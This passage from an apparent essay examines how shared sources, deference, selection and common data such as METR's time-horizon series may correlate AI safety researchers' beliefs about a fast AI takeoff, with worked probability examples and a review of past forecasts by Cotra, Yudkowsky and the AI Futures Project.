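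On Barnett's account, agreement is therefore further evidence only if an observer could not have predicted it in advance. This preserves much of what Lackey says about checking. Suppose the classmate is right five times out of six, and the copier finds and corrects half of any mistakes. When the two agree, the odds that the answer is right rise from 5:1 (83%) to 10:1 (91%). If the copier checks but would never change an answer, the odds stay at 5:1.

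Suppose ten people read the same report on takeoff and accept its conclusion that takeoff will be fast. Seven trust the authors, while three rebuild the report's model themselves but keep its assumptions. For illustration, suppose the conclusion initially has a 75% chance of being right, a 10% chance of being wrong because of a calculation mistake, and a 15% chance of being wrong because of a false assumption. Each of the three has an independent 50% chance of finding any calculation mistake.

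If none of the three finds a mistake, the 10% shrinks by a factor of eight, to 1.25%, while the other two figures stay the same. The chance that the conclusion is right becomes

75 / (75 + 1.25 + 15) = 82%

The three checks raise the probability from 75% to 82%. Even if a thousand people rebuilt the model, the probability could not rise above 83%, because none of them would have tested the assumptions. Goldman's argument implies that the other seven readers add no evidence if they would have accepted the report anyway. If some of them would have rejected a report from authors with a poor record, their acceptance is some evidence, as Lackey argues. But someone who started from even odds and treated all ten readers as independent judges, each right 75% of the time, would put the odds at 59,049 to 1.

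How the observer found the ten people also matters. If they came from a list of people who endorse the report, their agreement was certain in advance. The observer would need to know how many others had tried to rebuild the model and were not convinced.

Another of Barnett's examples applies to people who form their views by surveying other people's. A student asks three reliable friends who worked independently and adopts the most common answer. She may be more reliable than any one of them, but someone who already knows their three answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, if a researcher adopts the average of several published takeoff forecasts, her view gives no new evidence to someone who already knows those forecasts.

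### Double counting

A problem arises when others treat such a researcher's opinion as new evidence. Suppose two colleagues read the same analysis, which would move a careful reader's probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 60%. The second colleague reaches 60%, learns that the first is also at 60%, and moves up to 69%. That would be right if the first had relied on different evidence, but here the second has counted one analysis twice. The first colleague's view gives some reassurance that the second hasn't misread the analysis, but it justifies a much smaller update than separate evidence would.

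The error grows when people form their views in sequence. Suppose each person in a line receives one independent signal about whether takeoff will be fast, and each signal is right 60% of the time. Everyone starts from even odds and can see the probability each earlier person reached. In the table, the first two signals point to a fast takeoff and the next four to a slow one. In the third column, each person counts every signal once, and in the last column, each person treats every earlier opinion as separate evidence.

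| Person | Own signal | Probability of fast takeoff, each signal counted once | Probability, earlier opinions treated as separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | Fast | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | Slow | 60% | 69% |
| 4 | Slow | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | Slow | 40% | 96% |
| 6 | Slow | 31% | 99.8% |

The third person sees two opinions that both include the first signal, so they count it twice. The fourth person counts it four times, once from the first opinion, once from the second and twice from the third. The count doubles with each further person, so the tenth counts the first signal 256 times but their own only once. Half of the tenth person's apparent evidence comes from whoever happened to speak first. In the table, everyone from the third person on receives evidence for a slow takeoff, but confidence in a fast one keeps rising.

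To avoid this error, people can report their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe from their own study of the arguments, without adjusting for others' views. Later readers can then combine those impressions without counting the early ones more than once. The impressions may still overlap if everyone has studied the same arguments.

Economists call the error correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied it in the laboratory by asking participants to form an estimate from several messages. In the correlated version of the task, but not the uncorrelated one, the messages drew on some of the same underlying signals.

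Suppose that four sources observe the values 40, 10, 10 and 10, which average 17.5. A listener hears the 40 directly, but the other three messages each report the average of the 40 and one of the 10s, which is 25. Averaging the four messages gives 28.75, because the 40 is present in all of them. A careful listener can recover the original values by doubling each 25 and subtracting 40.

Enke and Zimmermann's measure of the error is 0 for someone who allows fully for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it. In their appendix, they report a median score of 0.68 among the 47 participants who received overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who received separate ones. In the example above, a score of 0.68 would give an estimate of about 25 instead of 17.5. Higher stakes made little difference. Average earnings in the version with overlapping messages rose from €10.25 to €19.17, but the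 median score fell only to 0.65.

In the experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, the error depended heavily on how complicated the task was. When participants had only two messages to combine, the median score for this error was zero, although individual scores varied widely. Most participants had the mathematical skills for the harder version but approached the problem in the wrong way. Drawing their attention to the correlation and the underlying signals had large effects on their beliefs. Readers of a long debate about takeoff have a harder task than these participants, because they often cannot tell which opinions draw on the same information.

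### How rational people can agree on the wrong answer

Even people who never double count evidence can settle on a wrong answer if they see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) proves this for a group whose members reason perfectly by Bayes' rule and have no wish to conform. In each period, every member receives a new private signal about which of two states the world is in, chooses the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and then sees what everyone else chose.

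If the private signals follow a normal distribution, a group of any size eventually makes mistakes more often than four people who share their signals. The actions of n people convey at most 4/n of the group's private information, or 0.4% for a thousand people.

An early consensus is hard to break. Once everyone has chosen the same action, a member needs strong private evidence to choose differently. Each time nobody does, the others become slightly more confident in the consensus, so the next member needs even stronger evidence. If a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's private evidence will almost certainly favor the right action while they all continue to choose the wrong one. The consensus eventually breaks, but this can take a long time.

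Harel and colleagues also show that the problem can start early. They consider larger and larger groups with the same total amount of information, so each person knows less. In very large groups, everyone almost certainly repeats the first period's majority choice for any fixed number of later periods. In their example, this gives at most an 84% chance of being right, while pooling the members' signals would give about 98% after four periods.

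Something similar could happen among safety researchers who see which colleagues change jobs, sign open letters or stay silent, but do not hear why. A false alarm or false reassurance could last because everyone reads the others' actions as evidence for it. The researchers could avoid much of the problem by sharing their evidence, since the result depends on members seeing only a limited set of actions.

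### When partners share a bias

Combining two people's estimates helps most when one is too high and the other too low. *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011) reports four experiments on pairs who made numerical estimates together. In the first, 66 Israeli business students working in pairs estimated nine statistics, such as an average family's monthly spending on food. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the average error fell from 0.376 to 0.325 once the students had seen their partners' estimates, and to about 0.291 when each pair had to agree on a joint answer.

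Most of the initial gain came from pairs whose estimates lay on opposite sides of the truth. Their average error fell by 0.12 after they saw each other's figures, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for pairs whose estimates were both too high or both too low. Discussion later helped pairs who had erred in the same direction identify the better estimate, but just trading numbers until they agreed did not.

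The third experiment involved 18 couples of competitive ballroom dancers, who had been partners for an average of 6.6 years. Each couple performed a waltz, watched it on video and predicted how five professional judges would score it on seven qualities, on a 100-point scale. The judges' scores averaged 29.5, while the dancers' predictions averaged 50.6. Even the more pessimistic partner in each couple predicted 43.7 on average, so both partners usually overestimated their scores and differed only in by how much.

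Exchanging estimates and then discussing them made almost no difference to accuracy. The average error was 23.2 points at first, 22.7 after the partners had seen each other's predictions, and 23.2 after they had agreed on a joint one. Averaging the partners' initial predictions would have given an error of 22.6. Minson and colleagues also found that the dancers considered both their own and their partner's assessments most objective when the two agreed most closely.

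The sample was small, and the dancers were judging themselves, which may encourage optimism in a way that forecasting takeoff does not. The experiment also had no comparison group of dancers who had just met, so it is not evidence that years together caused the shared bias. Still, it shows that such a bias can persist despite expertise, familiarity and discussion.

People can give too much weight to several colleagues who repeat the same evidence, but they can also give too little to a colleague who disagrees. The business students in the first study moved only about 30% of the way towards their partners' estimates, and the dancers moved 34%, although moving halfway would usually have been better.

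### Pushing an average towards the extremes

When forecasters combine many predictions, they sometimes push the average further towards 0% or 100%. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises the odds to 2 to 1. Each reports 67%, and so does their average. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, get 4 to 1, and report 80%. The average is too cautious because each person lacks the other's evidence.

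If both people have read the same piece of evidence, the right answer is the unadjusted average, 67%. *Combining Overlapping Information* addresses this problem for a decision-maker whose experts' opinions depend on one another because they share information. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a method of combining forecasts that allows for dependence.

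If the evidence follows a normal distribution and everyone started from even odds, the combined odds are the typical forecaster's odds raised to the power of the effective number of judges. Twenty forecasters who all report 67% should move an observer to more than 99.99% if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.1, the figure is 99%. It falls to 75% at ρ = 0.6 and 67% at ρ = 1. An observer who assumed independence when ρ was really 0.6 would be more than 99.99% confident when the evidence supported only 75%.

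The adjustment should move the average forecast away from the view the forecasters held before they found their separate evidence, and that view need not be 50%. Suppose two people read the same essays and both put the probability of a fast takeoff at 80%. Each then found a different piece of evidence against a fast takeoff and came down to 67%. Each piece of evidence halved the original odds of 4 to 1, so together they reduce the odds to 1 to 1, and the correct combined forecast is 50%. An observer who assumed both had started at 50% would raise the average to 80%.

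## Do beliefs about fast takeoff in AI safety come from common sources?

The case for a fast takeoff began in the mid-1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, which could then do the same. He called this an intelligence explosion. Most arguments for a fast takeoff that AI safety researchers use today develop Good's idea, and a few people wrote the best-known versions.

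### From Good to *AI 2027*

Good's idea does not by itself imply a fast takeoff, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this the central issue. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises his view: an intelligence explosion happens when using intelligence to improve intelligence raises the return on doing so again. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses a similar balance as a ratio, in which the speed of improvement depends on the effort going into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it further.

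Later researchers tried to put numbers on this balance. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, traces the history of such estimates. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had predicted human-level AI from the computing power of the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system like the brain. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement and added a feedback loop. In his model, AI research is divided into many tasks, and AI performs a growing share of them, which speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

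Much of the recent work depends on a single number, r, called the returns to research effort. It compares how much research improves AI with how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose that AI does all AI research and nothing else limits progress. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of software efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it. If r is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. If r is 1.5, each takes 79% as long as the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer and progress fades.

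*AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast used this framework. It estimated r crudely, by working backwards from its own guess of how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next. With its median figures, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The AI Futures Project later replaced this calculation with estimates of how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising research directions and learn from experiments. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if research taste is the only thing improving. The doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations.

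A shared framework is normal in any field, and this one can give opposite answers depending on its inputs. But few people have worked on it, and there is little evidence to test it against. According to the AI Futures Project, earlier work on takeoff consists mostly of qualitative arguments, such as Yudkowsky's, and models by Davidson and his colleague Houlden. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, said he trusted his group's model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. He did not expect much new evidence on takeoff in the following year, and he thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than the value of any one parameter.

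A mistake in a widely read model can easily become a shared error. *AI 2027*'s timelines model implicitly assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find. The forecasters did not notice this when they published the model in April 2025. They had also overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up research, partly because of a bug. When they corrected both problems in December, the median date for a superhuman coder became about two years later. Anyone who adopted the original date in the meantime also took on these mistakes, however carefully they reasoned about everything else.

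The framework now has supporters well outside the AI safety community. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that software alone could drive such an explosion. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, as well as Davidson. It cites a study by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared.

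The wide range of authors makes an obvious mistake in the argument less likely, but their agreement does not amount to 22 separate estimates of r. Chan and colleagues say that the finding relies on limited data and simplified assumptions, and that a software-driven explosion may be impossible if the computing power needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the leading companies has enough data to settle whether it does. If it does, everyone who relied on the estimate of r alone will have overestimated the chance of a fast takeoff for the same reason.

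### Whom do people defer to?

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who stated AI timelines had formed independent impressions of them. People might be treating each other's views as separate evidence when, as Clarke put it, "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". This could make people overconfident, and groups who mostly talked to one another might converge on a date for no good reason.

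One commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who said that they had heard it from other smart people, and that it came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI did reach the threshold about a year later, but anyone who had counted the dozen people as independent sources would have overestimated the evidence for the prediction.

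Another commenter argued that people often defer without noticing it. Someone who hears technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away may believe those reasons changed their mind, when they mainly trusted the speaker. The arguments are also filtered, because a speaker who favours one conclusion may not know or mention the best counterarguments.

In October 2022, Clarke then surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported that the most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any answer below them. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points to a first choice, two to a second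 and one to a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Some of these people rely on similar assumptions, so Clarke also grouped the answers. One group, named after Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. Another combined Yudkowsky with MIRI. Kokotajlo and the answer "myself" each stayed separate, and everyone else formed a final group. Clarke noted that other groupings were possible.

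Counting names in this way can understate how much people depend on common sources. Suppose 30% of a community relies on its own judgment, 30% relies on one leading forecaster, and 40% is split evenly among ten other forecasters. Two members chosen at random would then rely on the same forecaster about 11% of the time. But if all eleven forecasters started from the same report, 70% of members would depend on it indirectly, and both members of a random pair would do so 49% of the time. Clarke suspected this kind of indirect dependence, because some of the less frequently named people probably deferred to those at the top of the list.

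The survey has serious limits. Anyone could respond, so the 91 respondents were probably not representative even of the two forums. They ranked people without saying how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide for themselves how much study turns deference into an independent impression, and a commenter pointed out that people may like to think of themselves as independent. Clarke was surprised by how many respondents named themselves and by how many different people respondents as a whole named.

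The survey is also old, and it asked about timelines instead of takeoff speed. The difference matters because Christiano, who belongs to the most popular group, is the best-known defender of a slower takeoff. Someone who took their timeline from that group in 2022 could well have expected AI to improve gradually once it reached human level. The answers would probably be different today, because Kokotajlo's group has since published *AI 2027* and several other forecasts.

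### What do researchers say about takeoff itself?

Researchers have long surveyed opinion on the speed of takeoff. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when they expected human-level AI to arrive and how fast they expected development to go. But a survey of this kind does not show where the experts got their opinions.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere about automating AI research. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at writing code, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive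 growth more seriously than academics did.

This divide could have several causes. Company researchers see unreleased systems, so they may have better evidence. They also work with colleagues who expect rapid progress, and people who already expect it may be more likely to join these companies. Interviews conducted at one time cannot separate these explanations.

The way Field and colleagues recruited participants also favoured people interested in the idea. They invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. Seven participants came from literature searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", though these searches also covered critics. Ten came through recommendations and through contacts made at MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Participants also heard the interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion,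 which may have made their answers sound more alike.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares AI safety researchers with academics and engineers on related beliefs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while the other two groups averaged 3.27 and 3.57. The groups were closer on the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which all three rejected, with averages between 1.86 and 2.29. The survey did not ask who had influenced the safety researchers.

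### A shared measurement

Forecasters can also make the same mistake because they use the same data. One of the most important shared sources is a series of measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, but it cannot necessarily work alone for two hours.

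Many forecasts use this series. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses it to help estimate when AI will be able to take over all of a company's coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls it "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting that milestone. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and among his main reasons were a faster trend in METR's data and results from new models. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The UK's AI Security Institute has also used the series to estimate how fast AI is improving. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cites the series' doubling time to explain a change of forecast. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses the series to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything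 people can, may be about three years away.

Some of these forecasts also depend on one another. The AI Futures Project used METR's measurements in its model, and the METR researcher Thomas Kwa then built a simpler model based on that one. In February 2026, METR published Kwa's prediction that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. The AI Futures Project's model, with Lifland's median parameters, had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The milestones differ, but a reader could easily mistake the two organisations' similar dates for independent confirmation.

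In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the series. To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow and the strongest models' horizons too long. METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier models.

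Every forecast that relied on the series had contained this error, but its effect was small. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 20% reduction delays the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by

4 × log₂(1/0.8) = 1.3 months

The same calculation gives the effect of other changes to the series, or to how forecasters interpret it.

| Change | Delay at a four-month doubling time |
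|---|---|
| METR's correction in March 2026 (20% shorter) | 1.3 months |
| Other reasonable curves (up to 35% shorter) | up to 2.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without publicly available tasks (40% shorter) | 2.9 months |
| All horizons too long by a factor of two | 4 months |
| Full automation of coding needs a horizon of three years instead of one | 6.3 months |
| Full automation of coding needs a horizon of 100 years instead of one month | 41 months |

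The last two rows concern interpretation. In December, Kokotajlo asked whether full automation of coding would require a horizon of one month or 100 years, and in April he lowered his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one. The shape of the trend matters even more. In December, his median forecast for this milestone was five years later if he assumed that horizons grow at a constant exponential rate instead of a rising one. If the community shares a serious error about this series, the error is more likely to be in one of these assumptions than in the fitted curve.

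The measurements are also less certain than many of their users suggest. METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set. It had measured how long people took on just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. A critical post, *How to game the METR plot*, noted that the leading models' horizons during 2025 were between one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original METR paper's main authors agreed that many people overstate the precision of the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

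METR publishes its analysis code and data, explained the March mistake in detail, and tested how other choices would have changed the results. Errors in its time-horizon series are therefore easier to find and correct than errors in an argument that people pass on in conversation. The series also matters more for timelines than for takeoff speed. In the AI Futures Project's model, the time horizon determines when coding is automated, but the speed of takeoff after that depends more on estimates of research taste.

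By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to predict when coding would be automated, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He described the results as independent. But the forecasters acknowledge in a footnote that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of figures, and that Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified version of the speed-up model before choosing his.

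Kokotajlo's forecast based on programmers' speed relied partly on other people's opinions. Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast and that full automation of coding would correspond to a factor of 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which made the predicted date about six months later. Deferring to them may well have been wise, but it means that Kokotajlo's forecast is not fully separate evidence from theirs.

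AI companies' reports are becoming another common source. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for how much of its code and research AI produces, and the AI Futures Project uses Anthropic's staff surveys and revenue. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers, some of whom expected AI companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. If that happens, outsiders will have to rely even more on what a few companies choose to publish.

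### Selection, training and funding

A community can agree even if its members have no common source, because people who hold a belief are more likely to join. Suppose that 20% of computer scientists expect a fast takeoff, and that those who do are ten times as likely to go into AI safety. The proportion among AI safety researchers will then be

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 71%

Nobody in this example has persuaded anyone else. The high level of agreement also adds no evidence for a fast takeoff beyond what the original 20% provides.

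Selection can give a group a shared error even if its members' errors were independent before they joined. Suppose that people estimate the chance of a fast takeoff with normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If only those who overestimate it join the community, their average error is about +0.8. If the true chance is high, though, the people who stayed away may include many who underestimate it, and their average estimate would be too low.

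A commenter on Clarke's post compared AI forecasters with philosophers of religion. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them probably chose the subject because they already believed in God. The commenter suggested that anyone deciding whether to take transformative AI seriously faces the same difficulty. Another commenter said that the AI safety community tends to dismiss sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, along with whole fields that have few ties to it. If so, its members share some of their reasons for rejecting arguments as well as for accepting them. Both comments are personal impressions, and neither commenter measured how common the effect is.

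Training and funding can spread a belief after people have joined the field. New researchers at a programme such as MATS learn from established ones, and they may meet the same arguments in the same order. Open Philanthropy employed both Cotra and Davidson when they wrote their influential forecasting reports, and it also funded many of the people who read them. This gave grant recipients an opportunity, and perhaps an incentive, to adopt those forecasts, but it does not show that they did. A funder may also choose to support people who already held similar views.

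Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people for their takeoff forecasts before and after a training programme. If new entrants already expected a fast takeoff, the agreement would come mainly from selection. If they changed their minds during the programme, researchers would also need to find out whether they had learned facts that outsiders lacked or had just adopted their teachers' conclusions. The surveys by Clarke and by Field and colleagues did not follow people over time, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

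### Disagreement inside the community

The people who developed the argument for a fast takeoff have faced strong opposition within their own circle. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could improve its AI so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many organisations, which would make it hard for one project to get so far ahead.

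Christiano later challenged Yudkowsky on different grounds, in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) and in a long written exchange in 2021. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, so the world would see several years of accelerating change before the most extreme stage. Yudkowsky thought that a system could cross an important threshold with much less warning, as human intelligence had done during evolution. The two had read each other's work for years and knew the same facts, which suggests that people who share sources do not always reach the same conclusion.

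Rival schools of thought reduce the average correlation between the errors of a community's members. Suppose that two schools are of equal size, and that errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a school and 0.1 between schools. In a large community, the average correlation is then about 0.35, so the members count as at most 2.9 independent judges, compared with 1.7 if they all belonged to one school. A laboratory employee who consults only colleagues from one school loses this benefit, because those colleagues still count as at most 1.7 independent judges.

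Current forecasts also vary widely. In December 2025 Lifland, who co-wrote the community's most famous fast-takeoff scenario, *AI 2027*, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence in less than a year. He gave a 60% chance that it would take less than three years, which left a 40% chance of three years or more. The AI Futures Project had also revised its model to predict a slower takeoff than the one behind *AI 2027* did. In August 2026 it slowed the predicted takeoff again to allow for the time needed to train new systems. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote that update, made his own further adjustment for unknown delays by assuming a 25% chance that takeoff could not happen in less than six months.

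The break-even point in the earlier leaked-memo example was 29%. Lifland gives a 30% chance of a takeoff of less than a year, but his model gave 26% before he adjusted it by judgment. Two people who took their probabilities from the same page could therefore make opposite choices, although Lifland's estimates are conditional on AI having already automated coding.

People may also believe that their community agrees more than it does. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, an undated survey of AI alignment researchers, found that they generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. This finding is about timelines rather than takeoff speed, and opinions may have changed since. Still, a belief that few people privately hold could influence decisions in this way, if researchers defer to what they wrongly think is the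 majority view.

These disagreements are compatible with a large shared error. Lifland, Davidson and Christiano differ about how fast AI will accelerate, but all three expect the automation of AI research to be decisive. Their forecasts could all be too fast if some practical obstacle makes it much less important, or too slow if it matters even more than they suppose.

### Has anyone measured the correlation?

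Nobody has measured the error correlation, ρ, for beliefs about takeoff. To measure it, researchers would need forecasts from the same people on many questions with known answers, as Beaumaster and Schrater had for the Good Judgment Project, but takeoff is a single event that has not finished and may not have begun.

Researchers could estimate ρ indirectly from short-term forecasts. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to predict that year's benchmark scores, company revenues, effects on programmers' speed and public opinion about AI. Once the answers are known, researchers could check whether people from the AI safety community made the same mistakes more often than equally accurate people from elsewhere. They could also ask forecasters which sources they used, and check whether pairs who relied on the same sources shared more mistakes than pairs who did not. This would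 estimate ρ for forecasts one year ahead. Applying the estimate to takeoff would require assuming that people who make the same mistakes about next year's benchmarks also make the same mistakes about an intelligence explosion.

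## How accurate have the community and its critics been?

One of the AI safety community's most influential forecasts seems to have been too conservative, although critics often accuse the community of expecting too much from AI too soon. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, which she defined as software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and her median moved to about 2040. In Clarke's survey later that year, respondents deferred to her more often than to any other forecaster, so many people probably shared any errors in her estimates.

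### A forecast that was too slow

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score the date itself, but the numbers behind it are easier to check. Cotra asked when developers would have enough computing power to train such an AI. She counted in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If the requirement is k factors of ten above what developers have now, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

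k / log₁₀(g)

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes how John Crox compared these inputs with later data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The table applies the formula to twelve factors of ten, roughly the size of the gap in question.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Wait |
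|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 years |
| Only the efficiency of algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 years |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years |

One input therefore accounts for most of the error. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She then lowered the figure because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task might overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves faster at the frontier than on tasks that AI already does well, so her adjustment was in the wrong direction. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the predicted date for AGI moved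 from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on this input. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted the warning in a critique that was mostly about the future of computer hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used single values where it needed ranges. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and said Cotra's dates were too late. He was probably right that they were too late, but he expected a new approach to AI to overtake the existing one, and according to Astral Codex Ten, this had not happened by 2026. The existing approach instead improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

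Cotra's 2022 revision relied largely on a different argument. She had originally pictured an AI that could do almost everything a scientist does. She came to think that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could quickly develop the remaining abilities. If the field needs ten more years of work to produce an AI scientist, and AI speeds up that work tenfold, the wait falls to one year. Her timeline shortened partly because she gave more weight to the same feedback loop that would drive a fast takeoff. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, but people who change their minds about one often have reason to change their minds about the other.

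### Did deference make timelines too long?

In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people to refute his belief that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had held badly mistaken views on AI timelines and the risk of human extinction, that these views had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

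Several people with knowledge of Open Philanthropy disagreed with Yudkowsky's account in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Another, who had helped build Davidson's takeoff model, said its basic form existed by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT made rapid progress a common expectation. These recollections, from people with some stake in the answer, suggest that Cotra's median was not the organisation's only working assumption, but they do not settle how much it influenced everyone else.

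Kokotajlo made a related argument in an earlier forum exchange, in reply to a warning that short timelines might spread through information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. He said cascades were more likely to be making timelines too long. When he asked readers of one of his posts for their timelines before and after adjusting for other people's views, the unadjusted timelines were notably shorter. He also thought that people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet because they feared spreading dangerous ideas or looking foolish.

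He called this evidence weak, and it is, because it comes from a poll of one writer's readers. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 that fits it, where people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously and asked the audience to keep this confidential, for fear of drawing others into AI development. Such selective silence can mislead anyone who relies on published opinion. Suppose half of a group expects AGI in 10 years and the other half in 30. If everyone in the second half speaks publicly but only a third of the first half does, the average public forecast is 25 years, although the average member believes 20.

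People who share a mistaken belief that they have decades can also do harm, because they may all reject a step that would have been worth taking.

### Yudkowsky's own predictions

Yudkowsky has made errors in the other direction. Garfinkel (2022) collected several in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

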